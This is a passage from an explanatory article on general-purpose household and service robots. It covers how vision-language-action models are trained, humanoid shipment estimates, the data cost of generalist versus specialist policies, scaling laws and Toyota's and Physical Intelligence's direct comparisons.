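# General-purpose household and service robots: how they generalise, what they must sense, what they cost and who is liable

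## What is a general-purpose robot, and what does it mean to generalise faster?

A general-purpose robot is meant to do many different tasks, including some that its makers never specifically built or trained it to do. A single-task robot is designed and sold for one job, such as vacuuming a floor. Most robots at work today do one job over and over. Some robot makers want to build one machine that cleans, cooks and folds the laundry, while others would rather sell a separate machine for each job. Much of the case for general-purpose robots rests on the claim that they will learn new tasks and cope with new places faster than single-task robots can. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "general-purpose" and "faster" mean, since each term can mean more than one thing.

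A robot vacuum has wheels, a brush and a fan, and it can do only one job with them. Its makers know in advance that it must cover the floor, steer round the furniture and return to the charger before the battery runs out. It still generalises in one narrow way, because it works in homes its designers have never visited.

A factory arm has a general-purpose body, but once installed it doesn't work as a general-purpose robot. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) follows the standards body ISO in defining an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". With the right tool and program, the same arm can weld, spray paint or put parts on a circuit board. After installation, though, it usually repeats one routine for years, because the factory delivers every part to the same spot in the same position,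 and moving the arm to a new job takes an engineer.

Suppose a person tells a mobile robot with two arms to tidy the kitchen. The person doesn't specify any objects or movements. The robot has to put the mug in the dishwasher and the ketchup in the fridge, find the handle of a fridge it has never opened, and grip a wet glass without dropping or crushing it. Engineers can't specify all of this in advance, so the robot needs a policy, a learned program that turns what the robot senses into what it does next.

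### A general body or a general model

"General-purpose" can describe a robot's body. A machine with a mobile base, two arms and decent hands could in principle wash up, make a bed or stock a shelf, whatever software runs it. The term can also describe a model (the trained software) that can control many different bodies. Roboticists call the particular body a model controls an embodiment, which includes the arms, grippers, wheels or legs, and sensors.

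Some developers concentrate on the robot's "brain", others on its body, and a few try both, according to Rachman, Lemon and Brady's *What "Safe Robot" Means* (2026). Physical Intelligence, an American company, concentrates on the brain. Its co-founder Sergey Levine told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, that it aims to build models that "could in principle control any robot to perform any task". The Chinese manufacturer Unitree sells robot bodies in large numbers. Its best seller is the G1, a humanoid (a robot shaped roughly like a person). Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that the G1 is particularly strong in research and education, where buyers presumably do much of the programming themselves.

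Evidence for one bet is often no evidence for the other. If a single model folds shirts on two quite different pairs of arms, that is a reason to believe in general-purpose software, and no reason at all to put the software on legs. A humanoid that turns somersaults has good motors and good balance control, but it may still be useless at loading a dishwasher. (Whether robots will converge on the human shape is a separate dispute, which a later section takes up.)

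In robot software, a generalist policy is a single policy trained to do many tasks, often on several kinds of robot. A specialist policy is trained or fine-tuned for one task. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data for a particular use, so a specialist may have begun as a generalist. What it means for specialists to beat generalists, or the reverse, therefore depends on how the specialists were trained. A robot foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and used as the starting point for many robots and tasks.

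### How a vision-language-action model works

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot foundation model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes a recent VLA from Physical Intelligence with about 5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

Developers build a VLA by taking a vision-language model, which has already learned from large amounts of images and text to recognise objects and answer questions about them, and adapting it to control a robot. π0.7 uses Gemma3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, as its base and adds an "action expert", a network of 860 million parameters that produces the movements. The action expert is separate because text comes in discrete pieces, while motor commands are continuous, frequent and have to be precise.

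When the robot is running, the model goes round a loop:

1. The cameras supply images, some of them from the robot's wrists, and sensors in the joints supply the current position of each joint. A person supplies an instruction, such as "clean the kitchen".
2. A high-level policy breaks the instruction into a smaller step, such as "open the fridge door". A person can also give these smaller steps directly.
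3. The vision-language part processes the images and the text, and the action expert uses the result to produce an "action chunk", a short sequence of commands for the joints or the gripper.
4. The robot carries out the chunk, or often only the first part of it. Then the cameras supply fresh images and the loop starts again, so that if a cup has slipped, the next chunk starts from where the cup now is.

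In training, the model gets recordings of robots at work and learns to predict the movements in them. Ai and colleagues write the aim as

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_D\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t}, C_t)\right]$$

Here $o_{t-T:t}$ stands for the recent observations (images and joint positions), $C_t$ for the instruction and any other context, and $a_{t:t+H}$ for the movements that actually followed in the recording, up to $H$ steps ahead. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the policy $\pi$ so that, across the dataset $D$, the recorded movements become as probable as possible given what came before them. (In practice the action expert optimises an approximation to this.)

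The formula doesn't measure how well the robot did the job, so a clumsy recording counts as much as a skilled one. Averaging recordings can also cause failures. If half of them pass a cup on the left and half pass it on the right, a model that averages them will drive the gripper into the cup. VLAs partly address this with flow matching, which trains the action expert to turn random noise into one plausible movement instead of a blend of several. Ai and colleagues also add information to the context $C_t$. They label each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes, and they sometimes add a picture of how the scene should look a moment later. The model can then learn from slow or failed attempts without treating them as the way to behave, and at run time the operator asks for speed and high quality.

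### Where the training comes from

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce demonstrators' recorded behaviour, so it needs no definition of success. But the policy depends on what the demonstrators happened to do. If a small error takes the robot into a situation that none of them met, the policy may have little information about what to do.

In reinforcement learning, the robot tries the task, gets a score for how well it went, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Levine told Patel that robots would ideally learn this way once deployed, since a robot that practises by itself does not take up a person's time. Somebody still has to supply the score, and it is harder to judge whether a kitchen is tidy than whether a door is shut.

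Teleoperation means that a person controls the robot remotely, either to do the work or to record training data. Many demonstrations for imitation learning come from teleoperation. It is also a reason to be careful with videos of robots, because a video of a teleoperated robot shows what its body can do but almost nothing about its policy.

There are many levels of autonomy between a fully teleoperated robot and a fully autonomous one. While working on an earlier model, π0.5, Levine's team found that once the policy was good enough, they could improve it by standing next to the robot and telling it, for example, to pick up the cup and then put it in the sink. Ai and colleagues use the same method to coach a robot through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, then train the high-level policy on the coaching so the robot can later do the job alone.

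### New in what respect?

A robot generalises when it performs well in conditions that its training did not cover. In a household, the objects may be new, such as a mug of a different shape or a pair of shorts turned inside out. The room may be new, with the drawers and lights in different places. The instruction may use words or references that no recording contained. The task may be new, such as operating an unfamiliar kitchen appliance. The body may also be new, as when a policy folds a T-shirt on a robot for which it has no laundry data. Using skills learned from data on one body to control another is called cross-embodiment transfer. Roboticists call success in any of these conditions zero-shot if the policy had no training data for that exact combination of task, place and body.

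A robot vacuum has to handle new rooms but little else on this list. A kitchen robot may face every item in one afternoon, and doing well on one is weak evidence that it will do well on the others. For example, a policy that folds familiar shirts in an unfamiliar bedroom may be unable to operate an air fryer.

When the training dataset is large enough, it is also hard to tell whether a situation is new to the robot, even for the people who trained it. Levine described a robot that was filling a shopping bag when the bag tipped over. The robot stood the bag upright again, although nobody had set out to collect data for that. Levine added that somebody had probably picked up a shopping bag somewhere in the recordings, perhaps by accident.

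### Three readings of "faster"

The claim that general-purpose robots generalise faster can mean at least three testable things, and a robot could pass one test and fail another. The following sections test each meaning.

Generalising faster may mean that a generalist needs less new data for each new task. To test this, researchers would train a generalist policy and a policy starting from scratch on a task new to both, and compare how many demonstrations or robot-hours each needs to reach the same success rate. This comparison leaves out the cost of the generalist's earlier, broad training, which its maker has to earn back over many tasks. A company that only ever needs a robot to fold boxes may never see a net saving.

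Generalising faster may instead mean becoming useful sooner in unseen places. To test this, researchers can put the robot in a home that is absent from its data and measure how soon it does useful work. It is hard to say what counts as useful. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot which acts as intended 99% of the time, and makes 10,000 movements a day, makes 100 mistakes a day. Single-task robots start with an advantage under this definition, because a robot vacuum is useful in an unfamiliar house on its first morning. Levine makes a similar concession, that the more narrowly a company scopes the job, the earlier it can get a robot into the real world.

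The last possible meaning is faster improvement after deployment. Advocates of general-purpose robots expect a data flywheel, a loop in which deployed robots produce data that improves the model, which allows more deployment. Levine prefers to date progress by when the flywheel starts, and in 2025 gave five years as a median guess for a robot that could run a house by itself. The relevant measure is the rate of improvement, such as how quickly errors per hour fall as robots accumulate hours of work. By this measure, a robot that arrives later and starts out worse could still generalise faster. That would require many robots doing real work and mistakes they can learn from, especially recoverable ones, which the robot or a person can notice and correct without lasting harm.

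### How many robots there are

IFR put the number of industrial robots operating in factories worldwide at 5 million in 2025, up 9% from the year before, with over 600,000 installed during the year. Almost 250,000 professional service robots were shipped in 2025. Most of these look nothing like a person, and 117,000 were for transport and logistics.

Humanoids are far fewer and much harder to count. Rachman and colleagues report that about 2,500 shipped in 2024 but name no publisher for that figure. It is at least roughly right, since Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* reports that fewer than 2,000 were produced that year. Rachman and colleagues also give a projection of around 82,000 for 2026, from the Japanese market-research firm Yano Research Institute.

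Yano's figure of 82,000 humanoid robots shipped in 2026 looks too high. Counterpoint Research forecast in August that shipments would pass 50,000 this year, and TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) cited a projection of 60,000. Counterpoint has since counted over 38,000 in the first nine months, more than 16,000 of them in the third quarter, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). To reach 82,000, makers would have to ship about 44,000 in the fourth quarter, nearly three times as many as in the third. Yano's own November survey of AI-driven robots, *フィジカルAI世界市場に関する調査を実施（2026年）* (2026), expects only about 100,000 this year across seven categories, including humanoids. If 82,000 of those were humanoids, only about 18,000 would be left for the other six categories, including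 arms, carts and drones, unless Yano excludes many humanoids from the total because they are not AI-driven.

Counts of humanoid robots for 2025 range from about 7,000 to more than 20,000. The lowest, from the IFR, covers sales for industrial and professional service use (Tuoi Tre News, *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*, 2026). The research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000 shipped (Fortune, 2026), and IDC (2026) counted more than 18,000. The highest, from Interact Analysis, covers robots produced. Differing definitions explain some of the spread. Unitree built over 6,500 humanoids in 2025 and delivered over 5,500. Its figures leave out wheeled and dual-arm machines, which another firm might well include (Shen, *Unitree says 2025 humanoid robot shipments topped 5,500, beating forecasts*).

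Few of these humanoids do household or factory work. IDC found more than 85% of the 2025 deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours, and Interact Analysis estimates that real-world use grew by just 10% in a year when production grew tenfold. The picture for 2026 is less clear. Counterpoint still puts over 60% of first-half shipments in entertainment, data production and research, while TechNode reports over 70% in "industrial and commercial applications", a category that may include robots rented out for entertainment. IFR, in CNA's *Around 7,000 humanoid robots sold in 2025* (2026), says that institutions and companies bought most of the humanoids it counted in order to develop AI models. Those robots produce training data, but Levine's flywheel requires the data to come from work that is useful in its own right, and recording demonstrations does not meet that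 condition.

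## Why might learning many tasks make each new task cheaper to learn?

The argument that a generalist needs less new data for each new task has four premises, and Levine is their main advocate. First, tasks share physical structure, so practising one partly trains the robot for others. Second, models trained on the web supply knowledge of the world that nobody has to teach the robot. Third, a policy can recombine its skills to do things that nobody demonstrated. Fourth, a model that many people use for many jobs is exposed to more varied situations, which should make it better at all those jobs. Even if all four premises are true, the generalist could still lose money, because its maker has to pay for the broad training first.

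### What tasks have in common

Unscrewing a jar, turning a tap and fitting a plug all require a robot to grip an object without letting it slip, and to react when the object stops moving. A policy trained from scratch has to relearn these skills for every task. If a model has already learned them, the data for a new task only has to cover what is specific to that task.

Some of the best evidence comes from Generalist, a Californian company that pretrains its models (gives them broad initial training) on recordings of people wearing low-cost devices while they work. Generalist's *GEN-1*, published in April 2026, reports success rates for servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. A model with no pretraining averaged 19% across these jobs, and the same model with pretraining, called GEN-0, averaged 64%. Its successor, GEN-1, averaged 99% with about one hour of robot data for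 each job.

Only the rise from 19% to 64% bears directly on shared structure, because those two models differ only in pretraining. GEN-1 also had more data, reinforcement learning, human guidance and new methods at run time, so the rest of the gain has several possible causes. Since the pretraining contained no robot data, whatever carried over must concern the physical work and not a particular machine. But three jobs are a small sample, and Generalist says some other tasks it tried fell short of 99%.

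A newer model can learn a task from even less data. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, reports 83% average success after fine-tuning a model on five minutes of demonstrations for each of ten tasks. With a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds and no further training, the average was 59%. The tasks were short and simple, such as opening a jar or working a zip. Fine-tuning changed the model's weights by less than 0.15%, which suggests it mostly adjusted skills the model already had.

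Broad training also seems to improve skills that have very little data of their own. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) compares models trained on 300 to 30,000 hours of data. For six groups of skills, one of its robots supplied less than two hours of data each. Five of the six went from no successes with the smallest dataset to some with the largest. The success rate for flipping an object reached 20% with 1.2 hours of its own data. That rate is far too low to be useful, but it is hard to explain without transfer from other recordings.

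### When the recordings disagree

The same breadth can do harm, because a model that averages quick, crooked folds with slow, square ones may settle on a mediocre compromise.

Ai and colleagues tested this with π0.7 on T-shirts and shorts. They ranked their recordings by quality and speed, then trained separate models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. Models trained with labels for speed, quality and mistakes kept improving as the poorer recordings were added, while models trained without those labels could get worse.

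The labels are quite crude. The speed label is the length of the episode (one recorded attempt), grouped into intervals of 500 timesteps, or 10 seconds on a robot that takes 50 timesteps a second. Human annotators score quality and mark mistakes. Training omits all the labels from 15% of examples, and occasionally omits individual ones, so that the model can also run without them. At run time, the requested length is the 15th percentile of episode lengths for that task, so the robot aims to be faster than about 85% of the recordings.

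These labels work well against bad data. They help less with incompatible strategies, because two operators can fold a shirt in different ways and both deserve a 5. For those cases π0.7 has to rely on flow matching, more detailed instructions and pictures of the intended result. Labelling also takes human time, which adds to the cost of every hour of data.

### What the web supplies

A VLA starts from a vision-language model, which gives it knowledge learned from the web, so the robot doesn't need thousands of demonstrations to connect the word "spoon" with a spoon. Google's RT-2, announced in July 2023, was the breakthrough for this approach (Lee, 2026, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*). Levine told Patel that the ability to use such prior knowledge is the main thing recent AI has given robotics.

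In one π0.7 experiment, Ai and colleagues asked a robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when all the recordings of that task showed food being moved the other way. A policy that has seen only one direction tends to ignore the instruction and repeat what it has seen. The robot succeeded when a second model, pretrained on web images and videos, supplied pictures of how each step should end, but did much worse without them.

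Generalist disputes how much this matters in the long run. The company trained about 99% of GEN-1's parameters from scratch, and Generalist (2026) calls vision-language training a "crutch" for a field that was short of robot data. GEN-1's results show that a robot can master some physical jobs with little help from web data, but packing phones takes little general knowledge. A household robot must handle requests like "pick up the object I would use to eat soup", and the web is an obvious source of the knowledge they require.

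Levine concedes that web video is harder to use than web text. He compares learning from it to watching recordings of sport for a year and only then hearing that you have to play tennis. You would have learned much more if you had known beforehand what to look for. He hopes that models which already control robots will get more out of video for the same reason, but he calls this a suspicion.

### Putting skills together

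Patel objected that robots may not pick up unplanned abilities the way language models do. Language models have them because the internet has text about almost everything, but robot makers collect their data deliberately, so a skill that nobody thought to record may be missing. Besides making coffee, for example, a barista restocks the shelves and fixes the machine, and a robot might need thousands of new recordings for each of these tasks.

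Levine answered that unplanned abilities also come from compositional generalisation, which means combining familiar parts in a new way. He gave the example of asking a language model for a recipe written in the International Phonetic Alphabet, the symbols dictionaries use for pronunciation. Hardly anyone writes recipes that way, but the model was trained on both recipes and the alphabet and can combine them.

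In one of Levine's robot examples, a laundry robot accidentally took two T-shirts out of the bin and started folding one. The other got in the way, so the robot picked it up and threw it back in the bin. When the team dropped other things on the table, it put those back too, and Levine says it did so every time. His other example is the robot that righted a fallen shopping bag.

These anecdotes are encouraging, but they don't prove compositional generalisation, for three reasons. The team noticed the behaviour by accident, and Levine doesn't say how many surprises the robot handled badly. The behaviour may also have been in the data, since a person teleoperating a laundry robot will sometimes grab two shirts and put one back. (Levine admits this possibility for the shopping bag.) And nobody compared the robot with one trained only on laundry. If the laundry recordings were enough to teach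 the behaviour, that robot would have learned it too, and the behaviour would not be evidence that learning many tasks helps.

In a controlled test, Ai and colleagues trained one model on their robot data without the 20% that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. The model without the varied data did substantially worse on short tasks for which nobody had deliberately collected data. Both models had the same amount of data, so variety itself contributed to performance on these tasks.

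Generalist tried to check whether a task was new. It fine-tuned GEN-1.5 to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, then gave the robot a dustpan, and it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. The company searched the labels of almost 1.9 million recorded scenes and found nothing very similar. That is more checking than Levine's stories had, although a label search misses anything a person did in passing that nobody wrote down. Ai and colleagues argue that in practice it makes little difference whether a behaviour is new or a remix, because either way nobody has to collect data for it. That seems right, but a remix still needs its parts to be somewhere in the data. Success also drops on unfamiliar work. π0.7 often exceeds 90% on tasks it has seen, compared with 60–80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot.

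### How many tasks before it pays?

Suppose that a specialist trained from scratch needs $S$ hours of data for each task. A generalist needs $G$ hours once, and then $a$ hours for each task. For $n$ tasks the specialists need $nS$ hours in total and the generalist needs $G + na$. The generalist needs less data when

$$n > \frac{G}{S-a}$$

as long as $S$ is larger than $a$.

Generalist reports that it pretrained GEN-1 on over half a million hours of data, so $G$ = 500,000, and used about one hour of robot data per task, so $a$ = 1. If we assume that $S$ = 100, break-even comes at 500,000/99, or about 5,050 tasks.

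The answer depends heavily on that assumption. If a specialist needs only 10 hours, break-even rises to about 55,600 tasks. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) allows a rough check, since its best results used more than 550 hours of task-specific data on top of pretraining. If the company spread those hours evenly over the 16 sets of tasks it trained on, each set got about 34 hours, and $S$ = 34 gives break-even at about 15,000 tasks. If a single task needs all 550 hours, break-even falls to about 900. A policy without pretraining would presumably need more hours than either estimate, and on some tasks it might never reach 99%, in which case the generalist policy wins by default.

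Reducing $a$ has much less effect on the break-even point. With five minutes of data per task instead of an hour, it falls from about 5,050 tasks to about 5,000. GEN-1.5 also reached 83% with five minutes of data, not 99%. Still, learning from a few minutes of data is very convenient for the customer.

The formula also counts all hours equally, although they cost very different amounts. An hour of wearable data requires a cheap device and a person doing a job at normal speed, perhaps one they would have done anyway. An hour of teleoperation requires a robot, a skilled operator, and someone to repair the robot and reset the scene. It also contains less activity, because operators work slowly when they can't feel what the robot touches and the video is delayed. If a robot hour costs ten times as much as a wearable hour (another assumption), and $S$ and $a$ are robot hours, break-even falls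 from about 5,050 tasks to about 505. However, wearable data records a person's hand rather than the robot's gripper, which is partly why GEN-1 still needs its hour of robot data.

However, $G$ isn't really a one-off. Generalist had 270,000 hours of data in November 2025 and was adding over 10,000 a week. It then trained GEN-1.5 for more than eight months. A company that keeps enlarging its dataset to stay competitive keeps moving its break-even point.

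A company that supplies models to whole industries might well have 5,000 tasks among its customers, though no family has that many chores for a robot. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes this business. Since October, outside companies have been able to upload their own data, fine-tune one of its models and run the result on their own robots. Almond, which makes a two-armed robot, spent four days on this and got the robot smoothing the edges of spacers that go into its own assembly. Almond didn't have to pay for 500,000 hours of data. A company with one narrow job can therefore benefit from general-purpose software while selling a single-task robot. It still has to collect demonstrations, test the robot and use the failures to decide what to record next, so a new task takes a good deal of engineering work in addition to the hours in $a$.

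### What the scaling laws measure

A larger $G$ is worth paying for only if more data keeps making the model better. Scaling laws describe how fast that happens. For GEN-0, Generalist fitted the formula

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha_D}$$

The horizontal axis shows $D$, the amount of pretraining data, counted in recorded movements. The vertical axis shows $L$, the model's error in predicting the next action on a given set of tasks after fine-tuning. The constants $D_c$ and $\alpha_D$ come from fitting the curve to the results. If $\alpha_D$ were 0.1, ten times as much data would cut the error by about 21%, and another tenfold increase would cut the remaining error by another 21%. Error fell with more pretraining on all 16 sets of tasks. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving.

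Several papers have since reported similar curves, including *EgoScale* (2026), *IronMind* (2026) and *UniWAM* (2026). Most plot validation loss, the model's error on recordings held back from training.

| Work | Hours of training data | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EgoScale* | 1,000 to 20,000, from people | Validation loss | Almost exactly the same fall for each tenfold increase; real robots improved too |
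| *IronMind* | 250 to 10,000 | Validation loss | Falls by 0.058 for each tenfold increase |
| *UniWAM* | 250 to 5,000 from robots, with or without as much human data | Validation loss | Steady fall; human data helped only from about 1,000 hours |
| *GE-Act 2.0* | 300 to 30,000 | Zero-shot success on a real robot | Rises from 17.1% to 44.1% |

None of these curves has flattened yet, which is encouraging for generalist robots. But each equal improvement in validation loss takes ten times as much data as the one before. *EgoScale* finds "no evidence of diminishing returns", which is true for each tenfold increase in data, but each additional hour of data still helps less than the last.

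Validation loss is also only a proxy for what a buyer cares about, because a robot can predict almost every movement correctly and still drop the glass at the end. *GE-Act 2.0* is more informative because it measures how often the robot succeeds. Its model's success rate rose from 27.3% with 5,000 hours of data to 44.1% with 30,000, a bigger gain than all the earlier data had produced. That still means failing more than half the time, which is too often for the robot to be useful in a kitchen. The comparison also didn't hold computing power equal, so the extra data may not explain the whole gain.

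More data alone may not overcome some kinds of difficulty. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) measured how many demonstrations a policy needs to insert a peg, stack blocks and roll a ball as the permitted error $P$ shrinks. The logarithm of the number of demonstrations rose linearly with $1/(P-c)$, where $c$ is a limit specific to the task. So if working at a certain distance from that limit multiplies the data needed by 10, working at half that distance multiplies it by 100. Recording the same thing again doesn't solve the problem either, because *Mind to Hand* (2025) found that repeated robot data loses value with each repetition.

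### The 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that the missing data will hold general-purpose robots back for a long time. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images behind a large vision-language model. The largest dataset from teleoperated robots at the time held about one year. At that rate of collection, he wrote, a robot with as much training data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years. (He credits the conversion into years to a post by Kevin Black, who works at Levine's company.)

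The editorial appeared in *Science Robotics* in August 2025 alongside Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025), *Data will solve robotics and automation*, the written version of a debate at a robotics conference in Atlanta that May. Six researchers, including Daniela Rus, Russ Tedrake and Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, argued there over whether large sets of demonstrations would be enough (MIT CSAIL, *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*). Despite his headline number, Goldberg accepts that models trained on data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and questions only how soon.

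Three months later, Generalist in effect replied with a section of its GEN-0 report headed "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". GEN-0's 270,000 hours of data come to about 31 years of round-the-clock recording, and GEN-1's half a million hours to about 57 years. Dyna Robotics (2026) then announced a model pretrained on over 1 million hours of first-person human video, or about 114 years. By Goldberg's measure, the gap has shrunk in a year from a factor of 100,000 to around 1,000.

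Most of this isn't robot data, but human recordings evidently carry over to robots. *EgoScale* found that more human video improved performance on real robots. *Towards a General Humanoid Loco-Manipulation Model via Egocentric Whole-Body Human Data Pretraining* (2026) kept the robot data fixed and removed human data in stages. Removing the second stage as well as the first lowered average success in simulation from 87.8% to 79.4%. Goldberg wanted video paired with a robot's motor commands, and considered human video too imprecise because a computer has to guess the fingers' three-dimensional movement from a flat picture. That is a fair objection, but it looks weaker now than it did in 2025. Nobody has established how much human recording is as useful as one hour of data from the robot itself.

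It is also unclear whether a robot needs as much data as a chatbot. Levine told Patel that his company's dataset was 10 to 100 times smaller than those used to train models on text and images together, a far smaller gap than Goldberg's. He added that nobody knows how much data is enough, and that it is more useful to ask how much it takes to start the data flywheel.

The two men largely agree on that last point. Goldberg also wants working robots to collect the data, but he would start with single tasks and combine learning with conventional engineering, such as planning an arm's path by geometry. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has done this with package sorting and gathered 22 years of robot data in four years. That is far more than the one-year dataset in his comparison, but it comes from a very narrow range of work. Levine told Heater (2026), in *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data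 Will Define Physical AI*, that a model may learn little from some very repetitive tasks after the first few hours. He prefers jobs that robots can already do fairly well but that still go wrong in new ways.

If he is right, a fleet doing many jobs will learn more per hour than a larger fleet doing one. So far Physical Intelligence has tried this only on a small scale. The examples Levine gave Heater in May 2026 were a robot that assembled boxes at a chocolate factory and another that made coffee at the office. He described both as experiments.

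## Do generalist policies match specialists in direct tests?

The most careful comparison is *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute. They trained a policy on almost 1,700 hours of robot data and compared it with policies each trained from scratch on a single task. About 1,150 of those hours came from a public collection, and Toyota's own recordings covered more than 500 tasks.

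Toyota tested the broadly trained policy on each task both as it was and after fine-tuning it on demonstrations of that task, which made it a specialist. The results support broad training as a starting point for specialists much better than they support using a generalist without specialising.

The people running the real trials did not know which policy controlled the robot, and they kept the starting conditions the same for each policy. Every policy made 50 attempts at each real task and usually 200 at each simulated one. Some trials used ordinary conditions, and others differed from the training data, for example by using different objects. The trials included 1,800 real attempts and over 47,000 simulated ones in total.

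For tasks that the broad training had included, Barreiros and colleagues counted how often the fine-tuned policy was better or worse than the single-task policy by a statistically significant margin:

| Setting | Conditions | Comparisons | Fine-tuned better | No clear difference | Fine-tuned worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | Ordinary | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Real robot | Changed | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
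| Simulation | Ordinary | 16 | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| Simulation | Changed | 16 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

In ordinary simulated conditions, broad training usually made no measurable difference to performance on a single task. It helped far more often when conditions changed. This modestly supports the idea that generalists become useful sooner in unseen places, although a rearranged laboratory bench is much closer to a robot's training conditions than a stranger's kitchen is.

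### How much data fine-tuning saved

Barreiros and colleagues also tested tasks absent from the broad training, including coring and slicing an apple, setting a breakfast table and fitting a bicycle's brake rotor. In the harder settings, where conditions varied, the fine-tuned policy needed a fifth to a third as many demonstrations as a policy trained from scratch. This is the best direct evidence that a generalist needs less new data for each new task.

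Toyota's 1,700 hours of pretraining also break even after fewer tasks than Generalist's half a million hours. Assuming that the demonstrations for one task take five hours to record, fine-tuning saves between 3.3 and 4 hours per task, so Toyota would recover the 1,700 hours after about 425 to 510 tasks. If the public data is not counted, it has to recover only about 545 hours, which takes roughly 136 to 164 tasks. That is still far more than one household needs, but a company with a few dozen customers could reach it.

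### Where there was no gain

Without fine-tuning, the advantage mostly disappeared. In eight comparisons on real robots, the broadly trained policy was never clearly better than the single-task policy, and it was clearly worse in three. In simulation under ordinary conditions, it was better on three tasks and worse on four. Under changed conditions, it was better on four and worse on two.

This matters for household robots because a person who asks a robot to clear the table wants it to start without a few hundred demonstrations first. The policy without fine-tuning is closer to what they would be buying. Barreiros and colleagues suspect that poor language understanding partly held their policy back, and they saw promising early signs from larger VLAs. After finishing the evaluations, they also discovered that they had scaled some of the pretraining data incorrectly, which may have hurt the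 policy. The result therefore covers only one fairly small model from 2025, and a better one might do well.

Fine-tuning sometimes went wrong too. On a simulated task that required turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned policy succeeded in only 33.5% of attempts, far below the single-task policy's success rate. In 89 of the 200 attempts, the robot never left its starting position. Oddly, the robot did not get stuck there when the conditions changed.

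Most robotics papers use too few trials to detect effects of this size. According to Barreiros and colleagues, the range of plausible success rates after 50 attempts is usually 20 to 30 percentage points wide. Their own samples are large, but they tested only one trained copy of each policy, and training it again could give a somewhat different result.

*A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, a later paper by Lin, Arora and colleagues, most of them at Toyota, still describes the generalisation of such policies as limited, because the available robot data covers too few situations. The researchers look for other kinds of data to fill the gaps.

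### One model against tuned specialists

In April 2026, Physical Intelligence reported that a single model, π0.7, matched specialists without any fine-tuning for the task, a result that Toyota had not found. Ai and colleagues compared π0.7 with specialists the company had built from its previous model, π0.6, and tuned by reinforcement learning for one job each. The jobs were folding T-shirts and shorts, folding a button-up shirt, making a double espresso and assembling a cardboard box.

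The tests measured success rate and throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. Throughput matters because a reliable robot can still be too slow to be worth having. A robot that attempts ten jobs an hour and succeeds at 90% of them completes nine, while one that attempts five and never fails completes five.

π0.7 roughly matched the specialists' success rates on all four jobs. Its throughput was higher on the button-up shirt and the box, and similar on the other two. However, Ai and colleagues present these results as bar charts without exact values, and they don't state how many trials each bar represents. A reader can't tell how large a difference the test could have missed, so "matched" is a weaker finding here than it would have been in Toyota's study.

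π0.7 also came close to a second set of specialists, which the company had fine-tuned on demonstrations for jobs such as peeling vegetables, making a peanut butter sandwich and changing a bin bag. On four tasks that require memory, such as putting three mugs on a coffee machine one after another without repeating one, it did as well as fine-tuned models with memory, or better.

These comparisons do not hold the starting model constant. π0.7 is newer than the models behind the specialists, and it had more varied data and more detailed instructions. To isolate the value of specialising, the company would have to fine-tune π0.7 for espresso and compare the result with the original. The fine-tuned version may well be better. The company has shown that this year's generalist can replace last year's specialists, which is commercially useful even if a new specialist would be better.

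### The specialists helped to train it

π0.7 learned partly from its rivals. While the company was tuning the earlier specialists by reinforcement learning, it recorded their attempts, and it later included those recordings in π0.7's training data. Engineers call this distillation, because one model acquires abilities that other models have already developed.

Ai and colleagues tested how much such data mattered by training a version of π0.7 without recordings of policies running autonomously during evaluations. This version did worse on all four jobs, particularly in throughput. Another version had the recordings but not the labels for speed, quality and mistakes that distinguish good attempts from bad, and it also did worse on all four.

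The recordings included other policies as well as the specialists, so the test doesn't show exactly how much the specialists contributed. But it does show that broad training on human demonstrations wasn't enough. Someone first had to train a specialist to make espresso well. The company could then put that skill into a model that also folds shirts, so a customer would need only one model.

π0.7's training data included all four jobs, so the comparison with specialists doesn't show how much data a new job needs. It is more relevant to improvement after deployment, because the robots' own attempts, including failures, made the next model better, which is roughly how a data flywheel should work. But those attempts came from the company's experiments, and labelling attempts by hand would be expensive for a fleet of thousands of robots.

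The relevant evidence on new tasks comes from the experiment described earlier, in which removing the most varied 20% of the robot data reduced π0.7's performance much more than removing a random 20%. The test tasks included pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker, wiping office supplies and spinning a desk fan.

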